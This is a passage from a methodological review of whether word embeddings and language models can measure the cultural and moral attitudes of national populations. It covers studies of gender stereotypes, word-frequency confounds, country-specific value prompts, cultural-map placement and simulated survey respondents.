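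Languages whose embeddings linked men more strongly with careers had speakers with a stronger implicit association between the two. The correlation was 0.50 for subtitles (20 languages) and 0.48 for Wikipedia (25 languages). With so few languages, these figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval for Wikipedia runs from 0.11 to 0.74. The volunteers also reported how strongly they associate "career" and "family" with males and females. Those answers did not correlate reliably with the embeddings (−0.08 and 0.34).

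*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes another case in which embeddings matched implicit tests. According to an established theory of stereotypes, perceived warmth and competence are unrelated or even opposed. But Kurdi and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated for 20 social groups in 600 billion words of web text, as they also were on implicit tests. Embeddings may be closer to people's quick associations than to their considered opinions. That would be a problem for the researcher interested in Kenya, since Pew's divorce question measures considered opinions.

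Comparisons across languages depend on translation, so Lewis and Lupyan added a test within English. They registered their prediction in advance and used 31 tests of implicit associations on topics well beyond gender. When an association was stronger in American English than in British English, Americans tended to show it more strongly than Britons, and vice versa. The effect was small but statistically clear.

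These results don't settle whether a language shapes its speakers' attitudes. People may write down stereotypes they already hold, or something else may affect both the language and the attitudes. For instance, countries with older populations had stronger implicit associations even after an adjustment for each volunteer's age. Associations were also stronger where more job titles have male and female forms, such as "waiter" and "waitress", which Lewis and Lupyan see as a hint that language has an influence. Such features change slowly, so current attitudes are unlikely to have produced them. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan says the results are correlational but suggest a causal influence, and Lewis notes that critics consider the implicit test unreliable.

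*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed…* (Napp, 2023) compared still more languages, 82 in Wikipedia and 75 in Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. The scores measured links between men and careers, mathematics or science, and between women and family or the arts. Napp assigned each language to the country that contributes most to its Wikipedia edition. Among the 63 cases with full data, a one standard deviation higher level of individualism in a country was associated with a combined stereotype score 0.67 standard deviations higher. The figure for national income was 0.54. Only individualism remained significant when both were in the same regression. The career score was 0.042 for English, assigned to the United States, and −0.003 for Bengali, assigned to Bangladesh.

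Napp reads the scores as evidence that stereotypes are stronger in richer countries with more women in paid work and politics, the opposite of what many people would expect. Napp offers several explanations. One is that where formal equality is high, people may come to believe that men and women are equal but different. Another is that in a country that prizes free choice, observers may attribute a woman's decision to avoid mathematics to her nature, whereas elsewhere they would attribute it to social pressure. Human data give this reading some support. An earlier study of 26 countries found that people in more developed and individualistic countries saw larger differences between men's and women's personalities, and student questionnaires suggest a similar pattern for mathematics.

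Another explanation is that the text describes real behaviour. Men and women differ more in their occupations and fields of study in many rich countries, a pattern known as the gender equality paradox, and writers may be reporting it. However, the scores had no robust relation to how many women are in the labour force, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but not against one based on which fields women enter.

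The result could also come partly from the measurement. Richer countries tend to produce more text, and Sakai and colleagues found that the quality of their yearly embeddings depended strongly on the amount of text from each year. Noisy vectors blur differences between words, so a stereotype that is equally strong in two languages could look weaker in the one with less text. Napp found similar results using only the largest Wikipedia contributors and, separately, only richer countries, which makes it less likely that text volume fully explains the result. The word lists are also a concern because they were translated from American psychology and include "NASA", "Einstein" and "Shakespeare", which may not represent science and the arts in Bengali. Napp also notes that Western writers may discuss gender stereotypes more openly. Even critical discussion can strengthen the measured association,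 since an essay attacking the idea that women belong at home still puts "women" near "home".

The pattern in the text seems reliable, since it also held with other word lists, a second translation tool and controls for language family. It is much less certain that the pattern reflects what people believe. Wealth alone seems an unlikely cause, because American occupation words became less gendered while the United States grew richer.

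### Which beliefs the scores recover

In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 American online workers about 57 kinds of people, such as "judge", "toddler" and "thug". The workers rated how good, powerful, active and old each kind of person is, and how often they are male or female. They also estimated what percentage belong to each of five racial or ethnic groups, and rated how strongly each kind brings to mind institutions such as family, medicine or politics. Joseph and Morgan then tried to recover these answers and three earlier sets of ratings from twelve public embeddings, using several scoring formulas and word lists.

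The average correlation over all these combinations was 0.32. Correlations were highest for associations with institutions and also relatively high for gender. They were higher for goodness and power than for activity, and low for age and race. Joseph and Morgan cite a study by Garg and colleagues in which the correlation with survey measures was 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity.

The correlation depended more on what the survey asked about than on the embedding or the formula. A poor choice of embedding could lower it by up to 0.35, while the choice of formula made little difference. Most of the difference between topics came from how widely the survey's average answers were spread, which had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the embeddings recovered a dimension. If people think most of the listed groups have a similar racial make-up, small errors in the embedding are enough to scramble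 the order. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list with many racially stereotyped groups and few gendered ones might reverse the result, so the poor figure for race doesn't show that embeddings lack racial stereotypes.

Joseph and Morgan also tested single beliefs, measuring how often an embedding correctly ranked a group against others that the survey had clearly placed above or below it. The average was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. This somewhat overstates how well a researcher without a survey would do, because they first used the survey to pick the best-fitting method for each dimension. The rankings were almost perfect for extreme beliefs on which people agreed, but their accuracy was much less predictable near the middle. The workers thought that 42% of thugs and 47% of criminals are Black, the two highest estimates on the list, and the embedding ranked both perfectly. It did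 worse on how many liberals are Black, and Joseph and Morgan could not find out why.

Embeddings do best with beliefs that are already common knowledge. Attitudes to divorce in Kenya are harder to measure because Kenyans disagree about divorce, and a single score cannot show how they are split.

### The word-frequency confound

A score can correlate with surveys for a reason unrelated to what writers think. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found such a case in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a shared word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the association test on each resulting model, using Black and White names and pleasant and unpleasant words. They repeated the procedure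 five times and averaged the scores.

The scores correlated with all five measures of racial attitudes or inequality they tried, and the correlations remained after controlling for factors such as poverty, education, population and region. They then also controlled for how often Black names appear in an area's tweets, as a share of all the names in the test. The table gives the standardised coefficients, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

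| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

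Van Loon and colleagues explain the result by a chain of ordinary facts about text:

1. People use positive words more often than negative ones.
2. Embedding algorithms tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, so a rare word drifts towards the negative words whatever it means.
3. Black names are rarer in tweets from areas where few Black Americans live.
4. In those areas the names therefore lie closer to unpleasant words, and the test reports more anti-Black bias.
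5. The share of Black residents is itself related to many measures of racial attitudes, so the score correlates with those measures too.

The chain also explains the negative associations, which would otherwise be puzzling. Areas with more racial resentment had *less* anti-Black bias according to the embedding. If the score mostly reflects how few Black people live in an area, it will be positively associated with anything that is higher in such places and negatively with anything lower.

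Name frequency explains the results for some measures better than others. For implicit bias, the coefficient shrinks by about three quarters. For segregation, it falls only from −0.19 to −0.12, and it is also −0.12 under the standard controls, so its loss of significance is weak evidence that name frequency explains that link. The study also used one algorithm and fairly small samples of tweets. But the mechanism isn't limited to Twitter, since Van Loon and colleagues cite earlier work in which the bias scores of minority names closely followed the names' frequency. It may also partly explain why the link between European-American names and pleasantness proved fragile when Ono and colleagues whitened the GloVe vectors.

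Historical studies face the same risk. Asian surnames probably became more common in American books as immigration grew, and that alone could have moved their vectors away from those of rare, hostile words like "barbaric". Garg and colleagues checked that the vectors for each list of names stayed equally consistent over time, but this check does not control for frequency. A group that writers mention equally rarely for two centuries could also keep a steady negative score whatever people thought of it. The standard controls in the Twitter study were not enough, but a researcher can guard against both errors by comparing names of similar frequency or by including frequency in the regression.

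### Attitudes, facts and habits of writing

Even after controlling for word frequency, a score may reflect writers' attitudes, facts such as who does which job, or habits of writing. Researchers most often test the method on occupations, but the three explanations usually predict the same score for them.

The best attempt to separate attitudes from facts is the regression by Garg and colleagues. In it, people's ratings of job stereotypes predicted the embedding scores, and adding census shares did not significantly improve the prediction. They also found that when the embedding placed a job further towards women than the census would suggest, the raters tended to do the same, with a correlation of 0.65. This is good evidence that text contains beliefs about jobs beyond what the present workforce would explain. Some of those beliefs may be out of date, having been accurate thirty years earlier.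 The raters also reported what the stereotype is, so someone who thinks it absurd would give the same rating as someone who approves of it.

Embedding scores also reflect habits of writing, so they can differ between corpora even when the facts are the same. Using the same census figures for each corpus, Garg and colleagues found that women's share of an occupation accounted for 46% of the variation in scores from Google News, 13% in Common Crawl and 9% in Wikipedia. Part of the gap may come from the algorithm, since the Google News vectors used word2vec and the others used GloVe. The choice of occupations and scoring formula also matters. Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors of web text too, but found a correlation of 0.90 across 50 occupations, which means that women's share accounted for 81% of the variation.

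"Dentist" is among the ten occupations that embeddings link most closely to women in seven of the nine decades Garg and colleagues studied, although few American dentists were women for most of that time. A likely reason is that women in books go to the dentist. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, warns of the same error in simple word counts, where "he went to the doctor" counts as a link between men and doctors. Garg and colleagues caution against relying on single words in these lists, but mentions of customers and patients could skew the scores of a whole group of occupations that serve the public.

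Grammar can have a similar effect. In Spanish, a nurse is "enfermero" or "enfermera", and the article and adjective change to match. The Psychologist reports that DeFranza, Mishra and Mishra compared 45 languages and found more prejudice against women in the embeddings of languages with grammatical gender, even after controlling for national development and gender equality. The speakers may be more prejudiced, or the matching word endings may change where words sit in the embedding space. Embeddings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

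Embedding scores from news text also reflect the events being covered. In the *New York Times* between 1988 and 2005, words for Islam were closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the attacks of 1993 and 2001. Naming the attackers' religion in a report moves the vectors for Islam and terrorism closer together, whatever the reporter thinks of Muslims. The coverage may also have changed what readers thought, but the embedding would look the same either way.

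Kenyan disapproval of divorce fell sharply between 2013 and 2025. If "divorce" had the same score in newspapers from both years, the score would be missing a very large change. If the word had moved away from words of blame, the researcher would still need to check whether divorce had become more common and whether the papers had changed how they cover the courts, because either could also move the score. The most informative comparison would therefore be between two periods in which attitudes differed but divorce rates and court coverage were the same.

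## Can a model report what people in different countries value?

Word embeddings score single words, so they can show whether "divorce" lies closer to words of praise or words of blame, but not whether the writers of the corpus judge leaving a violent husband differently from leaving a sick one. Later models can turn whole sentences into vectors or answer questions. To study moral attitudes, some researchers look for a direction in the vectors that separates right from wrong. Others ask a model about a named country, or give it a values survey without mentioning a country. Only the questions about a named country target a particular population, yet many of the best-known findings come from models that answered without being given a country.

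### A direction for right and wrong

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, extended the association test of Caliskan and colleagues from words to sentences. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that gives each sentence a single vector, and expected a question to lie closer to a suitable answer than to an unsuitable one. For each action, they compared the question with two opposite answers:

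bias = cos("Should I murder people?", "Yes, I should") − cos("Should I murder people?", "No, I should not")

They averaged this over ten wordings, such as "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?". "Smile" scored 0.35 and "murder" −0.52. The dividing line between good and bad verbs lay near −0.2 rather than at zero, since the 50 verbs they had classed as good averaged −0.007 and the 50 classed as bad averaged −0.369. A researcher who read every negative score as disapproval would therefore have wrongly counted many harmless actions as disapproved of.

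The study had no human ratings for comparison. It reports a correlation of 0.73 between the sentence scores and the word association scores of the same 100 verbs. Jentzsch and colleagues had chosen those verbs because they had the highest and lowest association scores in the vocabulary. Choosing extremes tends to raise a correlation, and it leaves out the actions people argue about. The result shows that two text-based methods agree on clear cases such as hugging and torture.

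Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, did collect human ratings, and replaced the pairs of answers with a single direction. They chose verbs they considered positive, neutral or negative, such as "help", "lie" and "steal", and put each into several questions. A sentence version of BERT, an early language model trained on books and Wikipedia, turned each question into a vector, and they averaged the vectors for each verb. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. Because the questions differed only in the verb, they expected the widest spread to lie between good and bad actions. The score of any new phrase is the dot product of its vector u with this direction m:

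score = u · m

They divided all scores by the largest one in absolute size, which belonged to "kill people", so that they ran from −1 to 1.

Twenty-nine students and 234 online participants from various countries answered yes or no to 117 questions about actions. The model's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and at 0.79 with the online group's. When Schramowski and colleagues started from random verbs, the main direction correlated with human answers only moderately or not at all. The method therefore depends on researchers already knowing which actions are widely praised or condemned, much as the association test depends on its seed words.

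| Action | Model | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The scores separate killing time from killing people, which a word list could not do, but they rate eating meat almost the same as eating humans. The two groups of people also disagree with each other about meat and guns, so a single score can match only one of them. Most of the correlation probably comes from actions that nearly everyone judges alike. Schramowski and colleagues name divorce as an action that nobody can judge without context.

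A direction computed in each language might pick up differences between cultures. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, translated the verbs and questions into German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. They computed the direction in one multilingual model and in a separate model for each language. In every language, the scores correlated at between 0.74 and 0.86 with the answers of the online participants in the earlier study. These correlations don't show that the method recovered the views of each language's speakers. The participants were an international group answering in English, whose views may differ from those of Arabic speakers, for example, and nobody had collected ratings from Arabic or Czech speakers for comparison.

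German and Chinese scores were closer to the English ones in the multilingual model (0.95 and 0.94) than in the separate models (0.89 and 0.91), which may mean that English patterns carried over. The differences between languages often did not match those between human populations. The models also relied so heavily on individual words that they misread negation.

### Asking about a named country

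The first attempts to compare models with national surveys used language as a proxy for country. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022), Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein rewrote survey questions as sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___". They translated these into 13 languages, each tied to one country, for example Greek to Greece and Bengali to Bangladesh. The score was the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "important" and "unimportant". All three models they tested gave different answers in different languages, but the answers did not correlate significantly with the World Values Survey in any of its eleven categories.

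With only 13 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. For ethical values, though, the three correlations were close to zero (0.04, −0.02 and 0.03). The models also often disagreed with one another, which is hard to explain if they had all learned the same facts about these countries.

Ramezani and Xu put the country's name into an English sentence. For GPT-3, they compared pairs such as "In Kenya getting a divorce is morally good" and "In Kenya getting a divorce is morally bad":

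score = log(probability of the last word of the positive sentence / probability of the last word of the negative sentence)

If "good" had a probability of 0.02 and "bad" 0.04, the score would be log(0.5), or −0.69. The scores from five such pairs were averaged. One pair ended in "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". Because the last word is the same in both, the formula compares how predictable "justifiable" is after each adverb, rather than whether "always" is more likely than "never".

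When a country was named, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the World Values Survey, across 1,028 combinations of country and topic, and 0.50 with Pew's 2013 survey. With multiple-choice questions, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.66 respectively. When no country was named, the correlation with a set of ratings by English speakers was 0.85, although those ratings covered less contentious actions. GPT-3's training data included the Pew survey, and the model could reproduce sentences from the survey's website. But its scores and its ranking of the countries differed from the published ones, so it had not simply memorised the results.

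The estimates were better for rich Western countries than for the rest. For the other countries, GPT-3 rated abortion, casual sex, wife-beating and political violence as more acceptable than people there do. For the rich Western countries, it rated homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable than people there do. A model that blurred the differences between countries would make both kinds of error about sex and divorce, but this makes the errors about violence harder to explain. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English text often mentions political violence together with certain countries, and a model may turn that association into approval, just as reports of terrorist attacks moved the word vectors for Islam.

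*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) used similar sentences and found much smaller differences between countries than surveys show. The average variance was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. But the largest of these models had 774 million parameters, which was very small for 2025, and log-probabilities are not in the same units as survey ratings, so the comparison is weak evidence about current systems.

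Larger models do better. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 of them on 19 topics in 55 countries from the World Values Survey and on eight topics in 39 countries from Pew. The best models agreed closely with the surveys, but agreement was consistently lower for countries outside the West.

A model can achieve a high correlation of this kind without having learned anything about how countries differ. Suppose surveys in three countries rate stealing at −0.9 everywhere, and rate divorce at −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. A model that answered −0.9 for stealing and 0.1 for divorce in every country would correlate with the surveys at 0.91. To find out whether a model distinguishes Kenya from Sweden, a researcher has to take one topic at a time and correlate the model's answers with the surveys across countries. Ramezani and Xu's overall figures also mix knowledge of how topics differ with knowledge of how countries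 differ.

The psychologist Mohammad Atari says models get the moral values of the United States, Belgium and Germany "mostly right" but those of Egypt and Turkey "quite wrong and in systematic ways" (interview reported by MacAndrew, 2026, in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*). The article does not name the research behind this claim, but the laboratory and the question match *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Aliah Zewail, Atari and two colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026.

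*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that used a questionnaire on care, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers had answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They asked several GPT models how the average person in each country would rate each statement from 1 to 5, ten times each, producing 103,680 estimates. They ran similar tests on Meta's and Google's models.

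The models overestimated the overall moral concern of Americans, Canadians and Australians and underestimated that of Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians. Their answers differed most from people's answers in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, across all six values combined. They underestimated purity and equality in most countries. The pattern remained when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and questioned the models in those languages too. It also appeared with a different moral questionnaire in 63 countries.

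This is the strongest evidence so far that errors about named countries are systematic, but how to interpret it is less certain. The researchers compare the errors to human stereotyping, in which people credit groups like their own with more virtue. But if Nigerians and Moroccans give higher ratings than Americans on the questionnaire, a model that pulled every country's ratings towards the middle would make the same two errors without favouring any country. Differences in how people answer questionnaires may also contribute. People in some countries tend to agree with more statements of any kind, and a model that ignored this would seem to underestimate all their values.

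The participants had also volunteered online, so they were probably better educated and better connected than most people in their countries. The models' estimates may be less accurate for Egyptians as a whole than for the Egyptians in the sample. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-4o, released in 2024, and newer models may be more accurate.

### Placing a model on the cultural map

When a model answers a survey with no country mentioned, researchers usually ask which country its answers are closest to. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed OpenAI's models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They later extended the study to five models released between 2020 and 2024. Their method has five steps.

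1. Take the map's ten survey questions, with 393,536 sets of answers from 112 countries. Eight of the questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are indices, one of post-materialist priorities and one of personal autonomy.
2. Standardise each person's answers by subtracting the average for the question and dividing by its standard deviation. This lets a question with three options count as much as one with ten.
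3. Apply principal component analysis to the individual answers and keep two components, rotated so that each depends mainly on a few questions. A person's score on a component is a weighted sum of the ten standardised answers. The first component (PC1) runs from survival to self-expression, and the second (PC2) from traditional to secular values.
4. Rescale the scores to the units of the published map and average them within each country:

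   x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38
   y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

5. Put the same ten questions to the model, standardise its answers with the human averages and standard deviations, and apply the same weights and rescaling.

Only people's answers determine the weights, so adding a model doesn't distort the map. The two components account for 39% of the variation in the ten answers. A model and a country can therefore have the same position on the map even when their answers to several questions differ.

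Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as "an average human being" and tried nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", then averaged each model's positions. All five models were on the self-expression side of the map, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, at 0.24, and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands, at 0.21. The models varied more on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular.

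The prompt asked for an average human being's answers, and a point beside Finland is a badly wrong estimate of those. Researchers often describe such a position as the model's own values, but we can't tell from the answers whether the model followed the instruction and misjudged the average person, or ignored it and gave an assistant's usual opinions.

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average human being born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57. Depending on the model, the answers moved closer for 71% to 81% of the 107 countries and territories with complete data. For the rest, the answers did not improve or got worse, and some of the changes for GPT-4o were very large.

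| Country or territory | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |

The figure for Jordan shows that a model can have usable information about a country even when its ordinary answers look nothing like that country's. GPT-4o's ordinary answers matched Finland's almost exactly, but when told to answer as a Finn, the model missed by 2.43, about as much as its ordinary answers missed the average country. This suggests that the first match didn't come from an accurate picture of Finnish values, because naming Finland should not then have made the match worse.

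### Populations that models resemble

Ten questions are a narrow basis for judging which people a model resembles. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues used almost the whole World Values Survey. They collected 1,000 answers per question from a GPT model and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries on 262 variables. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

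For each country, they also correlated the model's answers with the average human answers across all the variables. They compared these correlations with an existing measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries with data, the two correlated at −0.70, so the model's answers tended to resemble people's answers less in countries culturally further from the United States. This figure describes the survey answers, although the paper's abstract links it to cognitive tasks.

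The result supports the claim that the model's answers lean towards the West. It is less clear that closeness to the United States explains the pattern, because similarity to the model correlated even more strongly with countries' income and human development, at 0.85 for both. The measure of cultural distance also comes from World Values Survey answers, so a model whose answers resemble the American average is bound to resemble distant countries less. The 49 countries are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

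A separate task avoids some of these problems by having the model pair words instead of asking it about values. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in Western countries more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. Over 1,100 runs with 20 such sets of words, the model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. But when Atari and colleagues broke the survey answers into principal components, the model was an outlier on the third and fourth, unlike any human population.

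Averages hide a further difference, because a country's people disagree among themselves. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared whole distributions of answers. Their collection, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 of them from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they took the probabilities that a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic assigned to the options and compared them with the percentages of people who chose each option:

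similarity = 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance

The Jensen-Shannon distance averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when they have no answer in common. If a country splits evenly between two answers and the model puts all its probability on one of them, the similarity is 0.44.

Averaged over all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even for those countries, it could be far off on a single question. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that answer a probability of about 1%, so a researcher who used it to estimate American opinion on this question would have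 been wrong by 40 percentage points.

Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a given country would respond. For China and Russia, this made the model's answers most similar overall to those of the country named, but on some questions the answers were caricatures. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, about the same share as in the United States, and 42% call it acceptable. When asked how a Russian would respond, the model assigned 74% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable", and its explanation cited family values and Orthodox Christianity.

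The models in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* understated the moral concern of several non-Western countries, while this one greatly overstated Russian disapproval. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but a researcher can't correct a model's estimates by assuming it always errs in one direction.

### The language of the prompt and the developer's country

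Durmus and colleagues asked a model questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, using translations checked by native speakers. The answers did not move closer to those of the populations that speak those languages, even though most Russian text, for example, comes from people who live in or near Russia. When they asked in English how a Turk would answer, the model chose government power to stop statements calling for violent protests, as 57% of Turks do. When they asked the same question in Turkish, its answer favored free speech.

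Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The judgements varied with the language, but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries, and they matched the survey answers best for Western countries. MacAndrew reports that Atari's group found largely the same Western lean in newer models when the group translated the questions into Spanish.

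In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in six languages. Their Hindi answers put unusual weight on sanctity, while their Chinese answers gave fairly high scores to all five moral foundations. The Hindi result may reflect Indian religious life, but it could equally come from the translation or from the kind of Hindi text found online. The paper uses the scores only to supplement its analysis of how models judge particular cases.

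These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest account of how a model might measure a culture, which is that the text in each language reflects its speakers' values and a prompt in that language elicits them. Models seem to apply much of what they learn in one language to others. A researcher interested in Kenya would probably learn more by naming Kenya in the prompt than by asking in Swahili, and would still have to check the answers.

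The developer's nationality is also a poor guide to the values a model expresses. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) applied the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey to Chinese models, and found that American values persist in them. If Chinese models also resemble Americans, American staff and raters can't be the only cause. The other main candidates are the training text and post-training.

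### When does resemblance count as measurement?

Every point on the cultural map has a nearest country, including points that no human population produced. A program that always picked the most tolerant and trusting answer would land near the Nordic countries or beyond them, even if it had never processed any Swedish text. Its answers might match Sweden's, but it would not be a reliable way to find out what Swedes think.

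A language model is a harder case because people's writing shaped it. One could argue that a model trained mostly on English text resembles English-speaking countries because it absorbed their values, so the resemblance does measure those values. Similarity declines with distance from the United States, which fits this argument. The resemblance to Finland and the Netherlands fits it less well, since little of a typical corpus is in Finnish or Dutch. Other causes could also produce the resemblance, such as company rules about what an assistant should say, raters' preferences and a tendency to choose the end of a scale.

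A model's answers can measure a population's attitudes only if they change when those attitudes change and stay the same when only other countries' attitudes change. If the prompt doesn't name a country, nothing ties the answers to a particular population. GPT-4o's position on the map describes GPT-4o under a certain prompt. A company can use it to see that its product may clash with the values of users in Amman, but it doesn't estimate any country's values, even those of the country nearest to it.

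A model's answers about what people in a named country value can be right or wrong, and the evidence suggests that they are often informative but sometimes badly wrong. Change in attitudes to divorce is a hard test, because in Pew's surveys disapproval of divorce fell in Kenya between 2013 and 2025 but rose in India. A model that predicted every country would grow more liberal would be wrong about India.

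## Can simulated respondents stand in for a surveyed population?

A researcher who asks a model what Kenyans think about divorce gets one set of percentages. A survey also shows how answers differ by age, religion or schooling, and whether the people who object to divorce also object to abortion. Simulated respondents could provide this detail, because each one has its own traits and answers every question separately. Most tests of them come from the United States, which has more good surveys to check against and more political text for models to learn from than Kenya does.

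### From a biography to a vote

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "silicon sample". The study used OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. Its method for simulating votes has five steps.

1. Take a real ANES respondent and look up their traits: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether they discuss politics. For 2012 and 2016, they also used the person's state and feelings about the flag.
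2. Turn the traits into a short first-person biography, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican."
3. End with an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for…", and record the probability the model gives to each candidate.
4. Count the simulated respondent as a Republican voter if the Republican's probability is above 50%.
5. Repeat this for every respondent and total the answers, for the whole sample and for each group.

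Taking the biographies from a survey corrects for the fact that people who write online are not typical of the population:

P(V) = sum over all biographies B of P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is a vote and B is a biography. The survey supplies P(B), the share of people with each biography, and the model supplies P(V | B), how people with that biography vote. Suppose 20% of Kenyans in towns and 40% in the countryside find divorce unacceptable, and the two groups are the same size. The national figure is then 30%. But if 70% of the people who write online live in towns, the average for online writers is 26%. Using equal numbers of urban and rural biographies brings the figure back to 30%, but only if the model's answers for each group are right.

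Argyle and colleagues call this condition algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. Their four criteria are that the model's text should be indistinguishable from human text, readers should be able to infer the biography from it, the answers should follow naturally from the biography, and traits, ideas and behaviour should be related as they are in human data. They set no numerical thresholds and ask instead for repeated evidence across groups and data sources.

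Their results for American elections were good by these standards.

| Election | Republican share, simulated | Republican share, ANES | Individual votes that matched | Matches among pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

Much of this success probably comes from the biographies, which stated each person's party and ideology. The simulation matched 97% of strong partisans in every election, but assuming they all vote for their own party would do about as well. For pure independents, who lean towards neither party, it did little better than a coin toss, although political scientists also find them hard to predict. The error in the total was largest in 2020, the only one of the three elections held after GPT-3's training text ended.

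Two other tests depended less on party loyalty. In one, GPT-3 and Americans each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged the lists. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance. In the other test, Argyle and colleagues gave the model eleven of a person's survey answers and had it predict a twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations between answers were on average only 0.026 weaker in the model's data than in the human data, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

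Argyle and colleagues recommend using silicon samples to explore ideas about American politics before paying for interviews. The word-list study cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

### Too little disagreement

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) reported much less encouraging results in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They gave ChatGPT the traits of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 and generated 30 simulated versions of each person. Each version rated 16 groups, including Muslims, immigrants and the two parties, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

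ChatGPT's averages put the groups in roughly the same order as people's did, and each fell within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient test. But the simulated answers varied far less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were also more hostile to the other side than real ones, often by 10 to 20 points.

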